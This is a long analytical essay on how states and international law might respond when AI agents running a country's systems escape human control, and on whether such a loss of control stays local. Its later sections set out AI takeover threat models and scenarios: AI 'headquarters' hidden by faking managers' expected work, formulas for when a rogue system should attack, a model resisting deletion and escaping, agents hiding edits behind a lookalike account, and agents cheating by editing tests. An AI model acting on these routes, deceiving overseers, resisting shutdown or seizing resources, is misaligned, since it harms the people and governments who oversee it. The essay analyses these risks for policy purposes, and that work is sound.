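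**Attribution.** The neighbours also have to show whose attack it is. Under Article 4 of the articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own, and Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their instructions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that, under Article 4, the conduct of any AI system a state organ deploys also counts as the state's own, regardless of what carried out the individual action. If a private company runs the system, the state must have directed or controlled the operation. This test is hard to meet. In the Nicaragua case, financing and equipping rebels and helping to choose their targets was not enough.

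Attribution is fairly easy at first because Norland's ministries installed the agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to a UN weapons convention have affirmed that accountability for using weapons cannot pass to machines. Responsibility is less clear if the agents have since copied themselves to a private data centre, or if no official has directed the ministry for two years. Article 9 covers the exercise of government functions when the official authorities are absent, but it refers only to a "person or group of persons".

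Norland might also argue that it never meant to attack anyone. Most writers on the subject hold that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force. Buchan disagrees and would instead ask whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm. He points to Australia and New Zealand, which count effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected". He also notes that when American aircraft bombed China's Belgrade embassy by mistake in 1999, China called the bombing a breach of international law whether or not it was deliberate. This evidence is only suggestive, because China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching Article 2(4).

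Under Buchan's test, a state that deploys a system without good reason to be confident about its behaviour is responsible for nearly anything the system does. Buchan doubted that existing AI could develop attack abilities its makers had not given it. OpenAI's agents later attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack, although OpenAI was testing them for hacking skill. Norland's case is even clearer because, after the first foreign complaint, its ministers could foresee the next attack.

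A breach of Article 2(4) does not by itself give the neighbours a right to use force. In the 2003 Oil Platforms case, the ICJ asked whether Iran had specifically meant to harm American ships, which suggests that stray damage may not be an armed attack. Even if the neighbours have a right of self-defence, they may use only the force they need to stop the attacks. That might justify destroying the data centre the attacks come from, but not replacing Norland's government.

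### "Unable or unwilling"

If the agents' attacks are not legally Norland's, the neighbours might treat the agents as governments treat an armed group based abroad. In *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, Deeks describes the doctrine that a state that has suffered an armed attack by such a group may use force on the host state's territory without its consent if the host is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. She writes that a growing number of states accept this doctrine.

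The United States and Britain have endorsed the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Australia, Canada and Turkey used similar reasoning in letters to the Security Council about their operations in Syria. Syria objected, and Mexico and Brazil have criticized the doctrine. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, opposes any reinterpretation of Article 51. Opinio Juris' *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2015) warns against counting every state that bombs an armed group abroad as a supporter of the doctrine, because such states may rely on other legal grounds. Brunnée and Toope conclude in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* that the doctrine has not won the consistent, widespread support it would need to change customary law.

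The doctrine fits Norland badly. A state can ask a host government to arrest the members of an armed group because the group is separate from the government, but Norland's agents run the ministries that would receive the request. The doctrine also lets the state that wants to use force judge whether the host has failed. That state could treat the president's statement that all is well as a sign that Norland is unwilling to act, if she is in charge, or unable to, if she is not.

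### Necessity and countermeasures

Necessity and countermeasures can excuse a breach of international law, but neither permits force. Suppose a neighbour has promised by treaty to carry Norland's internet traffic and now wants to block it.

Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility lets a state plead necessity if breaking the promise is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, so the plea might fail if Norland's hospitals relied on the connection. A neighbour that had contributed to the danger, perhaps by selling Norland an unsafe model, could not plead necessity. The International Law Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker that Britain bombed in 1967 to burn off its oil. The wreck lay in international waters, so the case is not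 a precedent for bombing a data centre on another state's territory.

A state that Norland has wronged may take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations to make Norland comply. It must first ask Norland to stop, and its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. But countermeasures work by putting pressure on a government, which achieves nothing if nobody in the government can stop the agents. Necessity does not have this problem, because it excuses action that protects the neighbour whether or not Norland is at fault.

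### What Norland owes its neighbours

Norland has duties of its own. The first is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm foreign states. Lawyers now derive this duty from a 1949 ICJ ruling on two British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946. The court ruled that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory in this way.

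The same judgment also limits what the neighbours may do. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect them as evidence, and the Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. By the same reasoning, the neighbours cannot lawfully enter Norland's data centres just to find out who is in charge.

The Trail Smelter case concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the US state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, if the harm is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The tribunal also made the smelter follow operating rules. Such rules are closer to what Norland's neighbours need than compensation years later. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states' human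 rights duty to protect life also requires them to address threats from their territory to people abroad, including a misaligned AI that humans no longer control. The argument relies partly on a regional court's view of environmental damage, which courts elsewhere need not follow.

The duty of due diligence covers only what a government could reasonably do, so one that had truly lost control might not breach it by failing to stop the attacks, though it could still warn others. It would have more trouble pleading force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control, because a state cannot use that excuse if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk. Albader (2023) argues in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* that the plea can never excuse unintended harm by autonomous weapons.

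The best model for a duty to warn is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It requires a government to immediately tell countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, and to keep them informed. An AI version could require details of the model, the known locations of its copies, and the stolen credentials and security flaws it is using. Since Norland's government may not know or admit any of this, cloud companies and utilities should be able to notify foreign authorities directly.

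A companion convention on assistance would need a bigger change because it leaves a country that asks for help in overall charge of the helpers on its territory. In Norland, that could put the rescue teams under the AI's direction.

### The strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel called this self-defence, saying that Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons and that a strike after the reactor had started up would have spread radiation.

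In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the Security Council condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It noted that Iraq had accepted international safeguards and that the inspection agency had testified that they were applied satisfactorily, and it said Iraq was entitled to redress. The UN Security Council's voting record shows that all 15 members voted in favour, including the United States. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and it did not respond when Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

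Osirak is therefore a strong legal precedent against striking an AI project because of what it may become, though it did not prevent later strikes. It is less relevant to Norland, whose agents have already attacked other countries, but the role of the inspectors is a more useful comparison. If neighbours attacked while independent inspectors were reporting that people still controlled Norland's systems, they would be in roughly Israel's position in 1981.

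### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers want to stop dangerous AI projects before control is lost. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, threatens its rivals whether or not it controls the result, so they will threaten to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

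*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), describes a ladder of responses that rises from spying to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical strikes, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. To prevent accidental escalation, states would explain the ladder to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that in 2023, before MAIM was proposed, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

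In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the proposal's defenders answer several critics:

- **Escalation.** Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that states might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that agreed ladders and inspections reduce it.
- **Detection.** Arnold points out that rivals' progress is hard to observe and may jump suddenly. Abecassis thinks AI systems that do AI research without people could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.
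- **Incentives.** Rehman and colleagues argue that giving up a project costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage, so the threat may not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.
- **Legality.** Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard the pursuit of total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger.

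The replies on escalation are somewhat persuasive, because states would probably spy on and sabotage one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. The reply on legality is weaker, because building a powerful AI is not an armed attack under current law and the Security Council rejected a similar argument about Osirak. The optimism about detection also depends on inspections that rivals have not yet agreed to.

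Deterrence is of little use to Norland's neighbours, because it works on people deciding whether to take a risk, and perhaps nobody in Norland is still making that decision. Sabotage could still shut down the agents' computers, but only if the neighbours could find all of them.

### A treaty that permits intervention

A treaty could settle some of these questions in advance. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The most detailed draft on intervention is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

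Under the draft, a member with a concern about another state would first ask that state to explain itself. The state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could then decide by consensus to order an inspection, and the state would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours.

Article XII of the draft permits "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes, where there is credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The draft bans annexation and regime change as aims. The executive council would review each action afterwards, and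 because the United States and China sit on it, they would help to judge any strikes of their own.

The draft also covers states that have not joined, and this is its weakest point legally. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that never accepted it, and the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties. Members could consent to intervention on their own territory, but they could not authorise themselves to bomb a non-member. Scher and colleagues rely on pre-emptive self-defence instead, which reopens the dispute about imminence.

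Even if Norland had joined, Article XII might not apply, because the draft is about building superintelligence, and Norland's agents may be fairly ordinary models that nobody can switch off. A treaty for this case would need a different trigger, such as repeated attacks from government systems combined with a failed test of human control.

### Legitimacy

States may accept an intervention that the law does not permit. An independent international commission concluded that NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia was illegal because the Security Council had not authorized it, but legitimate because diplomacy had failed and people in Kosovo were in grave danger. Norland's neighbours would have to make a comparable case to governments that distrust them.

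They would have to prove that the attacks came from Norland and that nobody there could stop them. For the first, they could give network records and samples of the malicious software to laboratories in uninvolved countries. The second is harder to prove, because a hostile government could order the attacks and blame its AI. Shutdown tests at data centres chosen by inspectors would also help here. Governments remember that in 2003 the United States showed the Security Council intelligence about Iraqi weapons that were never found.

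An intervention is a last resort only if milder measures have failed or clearly would fail. Before intervening, the neighbours should have refused Norland's traffic, offered engineers and asked for access. If agents are spreading by the hour, the deadlines for these steps can be short, which is a good reason to agree on them beforehand.

Proportion requires counting the harm to Norland's own people. The data centre that attacks foreign banks may also hold hospital records and pay pensions, so cutting its power for a day might be defensible when bombing it is not. Russia and Ukraine have both attacked data centres, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions this raises. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) argues that where states put data centres in peacetime, and how they protect them, may determine the danger to civilians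 in a war. A government could reduce that danger now by keeping hospital systems away from the computers that run its security agents.

Foreign forces also need a date for leaving. In 1999 the Security Council set up a UN administration in Kosovo for an initial 12 months, to continue unless the Council decided otherwise. Any permanent member could then veto a decision to end it, and the mission was still there 25 years later. In Norland the mandate should lapse unless states that did not intervene vote to renew it. The search for dormant copies may take longer than any deadline allows, but Norland's officials could take it over, with foreign engineers working for them.

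The greatest danger is that states will use "lost control" as an excuse for invasion. Russia claimed in 2022 that it was stopping a genocide in Ukraine, and the ICJ said it had seen no evidence for this. A false claim about AI would be easier to make, because most countries have some systems that misbehave. Under a broad definition, such as the European Code of Practice's, one model that its operators cannot reliably direct might count as lost control. Any rule on intervention should therefore use the narrow definition and require proof that humans cannot regain control without extreme losses.

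The neighbours could also promise to take no territory, chips or model weights from Norland, and let inspectors from uninvolved countries check their cargoes as they leave.

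## Whether a local loss stays local

Norland's neighbours could also do nothing. The result would then depend on what the AI systems do with a country they already control, and writers on AI risk hold three views on this. The transient view is that a local loss of control cannot last, because the systems keep growing until they control everything or people remove them. The stable view is that it can last for decades, as hostile states sometimes do. The conditional view is that the outcome depends on how capable the systems are compared with everyone else, so outsiders might safely leave a loss alone one year but not the next. All three views concern the months and years after the first rush of copying, when R no longer predicts much.

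### Win or be removed

In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AI systems with roughly human skills at research and planning are cooperating to overthrow people. People could stop them fairly easily while most of their servers were in a few known places, so the systems would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run computers and factories without anybody shutting them down. A human ally could rent one for them. Systems inside a company could also turn its data centre into a headquarters by faking the work that managers expect to see.

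From such a base, the AIs could earn money, buy more computers, recruit more people and develop weapons. Karnofsky expects people to hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries, especially while nobody is sure how serious the threat is.

The number of copies could also be very large. Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level model takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained the model could then run it for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds in total, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year. Rogue agents in an electricity company would have far less computing power than a leading developer, but even a thousandth as much would run 300,000 copies.

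Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a takeover can start small. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro set out against the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that a modest lead in technology and cunning can be enough for an invader who can turn local factions against each other.

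Readers objected that smallpox accounted for much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that it played no part in Afonso's success and reached the Aztecs only after Cortés's campaign was well advanced. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, reports in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that further reading did not change his opinion.

His examples still make the conquerors look more successful than they were. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, and the Portuguese never managed to close the Red Sea to rival traders. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Small forces can win, but we can't infer how often from three famous victories.

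Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, gives a reason to expect misaligned AI systems to end up with either almost no power or a very great deal. People tend to retrain or replace a system that they see pursuing the wrong goals, and a system with a moderate amount of power is visible enough to attract correction but too weak to resist it. He allows that training against obvious manipulation might leave a subtler kind that nobody notices, and that a system relying on it could keep a moderate amount of power. The agents that slowly took over a country's taxes might be in that position.

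### Held in check

The economist Robin Hanson argued for something close to the stable view in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design could go from a small project to overwhelming power very quickly. Hanson replied that economies improve through many small innovations, which arise in different places and spread through trade and copying. A single project has a tiny share of the world's resources and ideas, he argued, so to outgrow everyone else it would have to improve faster than all of them combined. In an earlier essay he had criticized "dreams of autarky", the habit of imagining future technologies as self-contained when real factories and cities get almost everything they use from elsewhere.

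Events since then have not settled the debate. Several leading AI companies have stayed close to one another in capability, as Hanson would expect. But AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI, which is the feedback Yudkowsky had in mind.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, doubts that a capable system would want to conquer anyone, because war destroys resources and can end in defeat, while a very skilled system could become extremely rich through lawful trade. If people were weak enough for the system to beat easily, they would also pose little threat to it, and it would gain little from a war. Barnett also doubts that AI systems would act as one group. Wealth among people, revenue among firms and power among countries are all very unequal, but one person, firm or country rarely has more than 80% of the total. In notes for a longer critique, he put the chance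 of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thought it might be much higher in the very long run.

His critics pointed out that an AI's advantage may be temporary. If people are about to replace it with a better-behaved model, it has to use its power soon or lose it, and peaceful bargains that transfer a lot of power are hard to arrange quickly.

The balance between trade and war has also changed before. The historian Richard Saller estimated that output per person in the Roman world rose by perhaps 25% over three centuries, while conquest increased the Roman state's population from about 5 million to more than 60 million. Industry made conquest much less attractive, because modern wars destroy the factories and kill the skilled workers that make territory valuable. An AI that could rebuild factories quickly and copy its best workers would lose less from a war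 than any modern state.

### A question of relative strength

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term, could dominate the whole world. An AI with a major strategic advantage could cause a global catastrophe, which Sotala defines as at least ten million deaths, but could not rule afterwards. AI systems that held Norland's army and a few dangerous laboratories might have a major advantage but not a decisive one. The loss could then stay local for years because their threats deterred outsiders from trying to end it.

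Carlsmith, a philosopher, makes a similar distinction based on how vulnerable people are. In a local vulnerability condition, an AI might succeed in doing something serious, such as preventing its developers from changing its goals, but people are unlikely to lose control altogether. In a global vulnerability condition, a failure to restrain AI systems has a real chance of being irreversible. The same rogue agents in a firm could create either condition, depending on what they could reach from there.

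Carlsmith also asks when it would be rational for an AI to make an attempt. In a simplified version of his framework, a system that already holds a territory gains from attacking the rest of the world only if

p > (S − F) / (W − F)

Here p is the chance of success, S is the value to the system of staying as it is, F is the value of trying and failing, and W is the value of winning, minus anything the system dislikes about the methods. Suppose F is 0 and S is 1. If W is 10, the system should attack once its chance of success passes 10%. If W is 1.5, it should wait until the chance is about 67%.

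Nobody knows these values for future systems, so we can't use the formula to predict what such a system would do. But it does show why the stable view becomes less plausible as AI improves. When success is nearly certain, the system should attack even if it values winning only slightly more than what it has.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The three views also disagree about matters of fact, and relative growth is the easiest of these to put into numbers. If a territory produces a share s of world output and grows at a yearly rate g, while the rest of the world grows at r, it matches the rest after

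t = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + r)) years

With the rest of the world growing at 3%, the results are:

| Territory's growth per year | Starts with 0.1% of world output | Starts with 2% | Starts with 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 years | 59 years | 17 years |
| 30% | 30 years | 17 years | 5 years |
| 100% | 10 years | 6 years | Under 2 years |

China grew at about 10% a year for three decades. At that rate, outsiders would have two generations to deal with a territory that started at 2%. Economies can grow much faster for a while. Guyana's grew by more than 60% in 2022, but it did so by selling oil to foreign customers from platforms that foreign companies had built.

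Trade could speed up the territory's growth, but it could also slow its relative rise by spreading its technology. A territory that starts with 2% of world output and grows 30% a year would need 32 years to match the rest of the world, instead of 17, if its technology raised growth elsewhere to 15%. An embargo would slow the territory's own growth. Suppose outsiders stop selling it chips and machinery after five years, when it has about 6% of world output. If its growth then falls to 8% while growth elsewhere stays at 3%, it needs another 58 years to match the rest. But a territory that doubled its output every year would already have 36% of world output after five years, and an embargo would also hurt the outsiders badly.

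Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth, without any aggression. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, a country with more than half of world output could pull away even if it traded with nobody, and could refuse any trade that threatened its lead. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, though in practice its technology would tend to spread to its trading partners. Forethought calls these conclusions speculative.

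A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation could outgrow all others with a head start of months or years. Once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no employees are left to leak it and no human spies can join the team. The argument assumes that the rest of the world neither attacks the country nor imposes a very strong embargo, the two responses outsiders would be most likely to consider if they knew that AI was in charge.

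The industrial revolution is the usual precedent, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with it. Technology spread slowly then. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. On the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures, that share peaked at only about 9%, around 1870.

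Yet Britain went on to rule about a quarter of the world's land. An AI-run territory could likewise become dangerous long before its output matched everyone else's, so the years in the table are a poor guide to how long outsiders can safely wait.

### Running without people

AI systems are self-sufficient if they can keep running and repair their own hardware and power supply without human cooperation. Until they are, workers and suppliers have a way to stop them, and the stable view relies heavily on this.

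Computers themselves need little maintenance. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel container and left it on the seabed off Orkney for two years. The servers failed about one-eighth as often as similar ones on land, even though nobody could repair them. But their electricity came through a cable from the shore, where people ran the grid.

Growing without help is much harder for a base than surviving. If a tenth of its chips fail each year, roughly the rate Meta's figures implied, a base has to obtain new chips equal to 40% of its stock every year to grow by 30%. Even ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the most advanced chip factories rely on, buys from about 5,000 suppliers. This is strong evidence for Hanson's point about autarky. A base could use older kinds of chip, which more countries can make, but it would need more of them and more electricity to run them.

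The AI headquarters Karnofsky describes avoids much of this difficulty because people supply it. Allies rent the buildings and buy the servers, and manufacturers may build robots without knowing that the AI has put a back door in them. A system could therefore grow for years without being self-sufficient, as long as outsiders did not know what they were supplying or did not want to stop. But it could use those years to learn to do without them. Once it could make its own chips and repair its own power stations, an embargo would achieve little.

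### Other AI systems

Rival AI systems can restrain a rogue one only if they stay on people's side. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power would not help if AI systems shared goals that people do not have and were willing to cooperate against people. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of people. Barnett expects AI systems to compete with one another as well as with people.

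Carlsmith's view lies between these two. If one copy of a model is misaligned, the other copies probably are too. Models from different companies are less likely to be misaligned together, although similar training methods could give them similar faults. Systems with different goals might also make a deal with each other. He therefore thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage, but will find it much harder to do so without relying on other powerful AI systems. Some of the work could go to systems less likely to join a revolt, such as an AI that checks code for back doors and has no long-term aims.

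The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated readily. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that the agents did not free-ride. They pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and several of those that agreed ended their runs early. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so their cooperation is only weak evidence that rival AIs would do the same.

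Semafor treats the incident as a real-world test of whether friendly AI will be available to counter rogue AI, and its verdict that this defense fell short seems too harsh. Hugging Face's own AI helped find the intrusion, and only safety filters kept the leading commercial models from helping too. Companies could solve that problem by arranging access for defenders in advance.

Players in a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, a scenario about superhuman AI, made a different mistake. According to one of them, they responded to an obviously rogue AI by unplugging all the servers, which also switched off any AI that might have competed with the rogue one. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a copy of the rogue AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that this copy would probably outmanoeuvre everyone.

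### Noticing in time

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points out that rebels often avoid hopeless fights but move quickly once they see a chance of winning.

AI agents have already tried to disguise what they were doing. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On 26 May they began making some edits from an account that imitated an administrator's name by replacing a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. Known cases like this are a biased sample because they leave out the disguises that worked.

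Staying hidden for years would be much harder. If outsiders had a 5% chance of noticing a base in any month, its chance of remaining hidden for six years would be 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%. The monthly figure is invented, and a good disguise would lower it. But a growing base buys more electricity, chips and land, which gives people more to notice. Outsiders are therefore more likely to know about a large AI-run territory and tolerate it than never to have found it.

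### Paying for removal

Tolerating a local loss of control may be cheaper at first, but ending it gets more expensive over time. Suppose a territory starts with 2% of world output and grows 30% a year, and the rest of the world buys a tenth of what it produces. If outsiders could find no substitutes, giving up those purchases would cost them about 0.2% of their own output at the start and about 2% after ten years. A 2% loss is the size of a recession, and it doesn't include any military cost.

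An embargo would also hurt some countries more than others. A country that got cheap medicines or military help from the AI would have good reason to stay out, as North Korea's trading partners did. A firm is easier to deal with, because its customers can usually find another supplier and a court can order it to close. OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable training without being forced to, which suggests that a company will accept a pause of a few weeks, but not that a government would give up its power supply or pension system.

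### Two scenarios in detail

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a scenario in which several superhuman AI systems compete. Three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development, and a misaligned model called Agent-4 resists its developer's attempts to get rid of it.

Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, then makes a pact with the AI that already does most of the work at China's leading laboratory. After Washington and Beijing both decide to shut it down, Agent-4 escapes, publishes its weights and offers its services to other governments. More than a dozen refuse American inspections and start using it, despite sanctions. The two rogue systems put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they bargain with an American AI that is loyal to people. Under the deal, people keep the Earth and the rogue systems get three-quarters of the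 resources in space. Governments at first have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power to enforce the treaty.

In this story, the loss of control spreads beyond the company because spies want the model, and across borders because governments want its help. It stops short of a takeover because the United States and its loyal AI have narrowly regained the lead, so the rogue systems would probably lose an open war. If people had fallen a year behind, or if the loyal AI had been secretly misaligned too, the rogue systems would have had little reason to bargain. The scenario's author thinks the deal could have collapsed at any time, and had it hold largely because that was easier to model.

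Alvin Anestrand's Rogue Replication scenario also starts from *AI 2027*, but in it a population of AI systems copies itself outside human control. The AI Agent-4 escapes and takes command of them. Meanwhile, the United States and China cooperate to build an aligned superintelligence, and Agent-4 secures a place in the AI that governs afterwards.

In both scenarios, the rogue systems survive but do not win, which counts against the simplest form of the transient view. But the scenarios are closely related fiction. Both take their very rapid rise in AI ability from *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped to write, and in both, people never find every copy of Agent-4. Governments would have years to find the copies and cut off their hosts if progress were slower, while Agent-4 might not have needed to share anything if it were faster.

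### Readings of July 2026

Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack on Hugging Face "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The post gives her personal view, not METR's. This is her most quoted remark about the attack, and Platformer repeated it along with her qualification that such a takeover would begin with the AI company itself.

Cotra was comparing the incident with the cheating known six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened answer files. She thought another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. She was not estimating a 50% chance of a takeover.

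On 30 August she added the later steps in response to questions. The hidden agents would bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed over more work, the agents could come to control its AI development. By then, governments and armies might depend on its models. She expected agents to be capable of setting up such a deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

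This is the transient view applied to a firm. Its least certain part is the long period between starting a hidden deployment and controlling the company, when one thorough investigation could end the deployment. In the spring, METR thought no rogue deployment would survive such an investigation, but expected that to change.

Other writers draw more ordinary conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail badly however careful their operators are. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would rather read about it in the dry style of an air-crash report. Moody thinks the word "rogue" wrongly treats software as a person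 and hides more important issues.

By contrast, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

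Even if the attack was an accident, the next one might not stay small, because accidents can spread too. But the July agents were trying to raise a test score, and nothing suggests that they planned to keep control of Hugging Face once they had done so. Their behaviour is good evidence that agents can cooperate to break into a company, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it were trying to keep control of one.

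### Evidence that would favour each view

Future incidents could provide better evidence if investigators record how large a rogue system was at different times as well as how it got in.

| Level | Transient | Stable | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Hidden agents keep gaining accounts and computing power until staff remove them or they escape | Hidden agents last for many months without growing, even though they could | Staff with the newest defensive AI remove them, and staff with older tools fail |
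| Sector | Agents at one utility take over others unless operators remove them all | Utilities live for years with agents that nobody fully directs, and service stays reliable | Utilities with skilled manual crews regain control, and the rest do not |
| Country | Its share of the world's output and computing power rises every year, despite sanctions | It goes on trading, depends on imported parts and stops growing | It grows when it gets better chips and models than its neighbours, and stops when they catch up |

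A single case could mislead, because agents that stayed the same size for a year might not have been trying to grow, or might have been waiting for a better moment. Investigators could learn more from what the agents did when extra computing power became available to them. If they repeatedly left it alone when nobody appeared to be watching, that would be real evidence for the stable view.

Firms will probably supply this evidence first, because they use the most capable agents and can inspect their own machines. For a country, the most useful early sign may be what it tries to make at home. An AI-run state that kept buying foreign chips and spare parts would still depend on people abroad, but if it put most of its resources into making its own, at several times the cost of importing them, it would be preparing to end that dependence.
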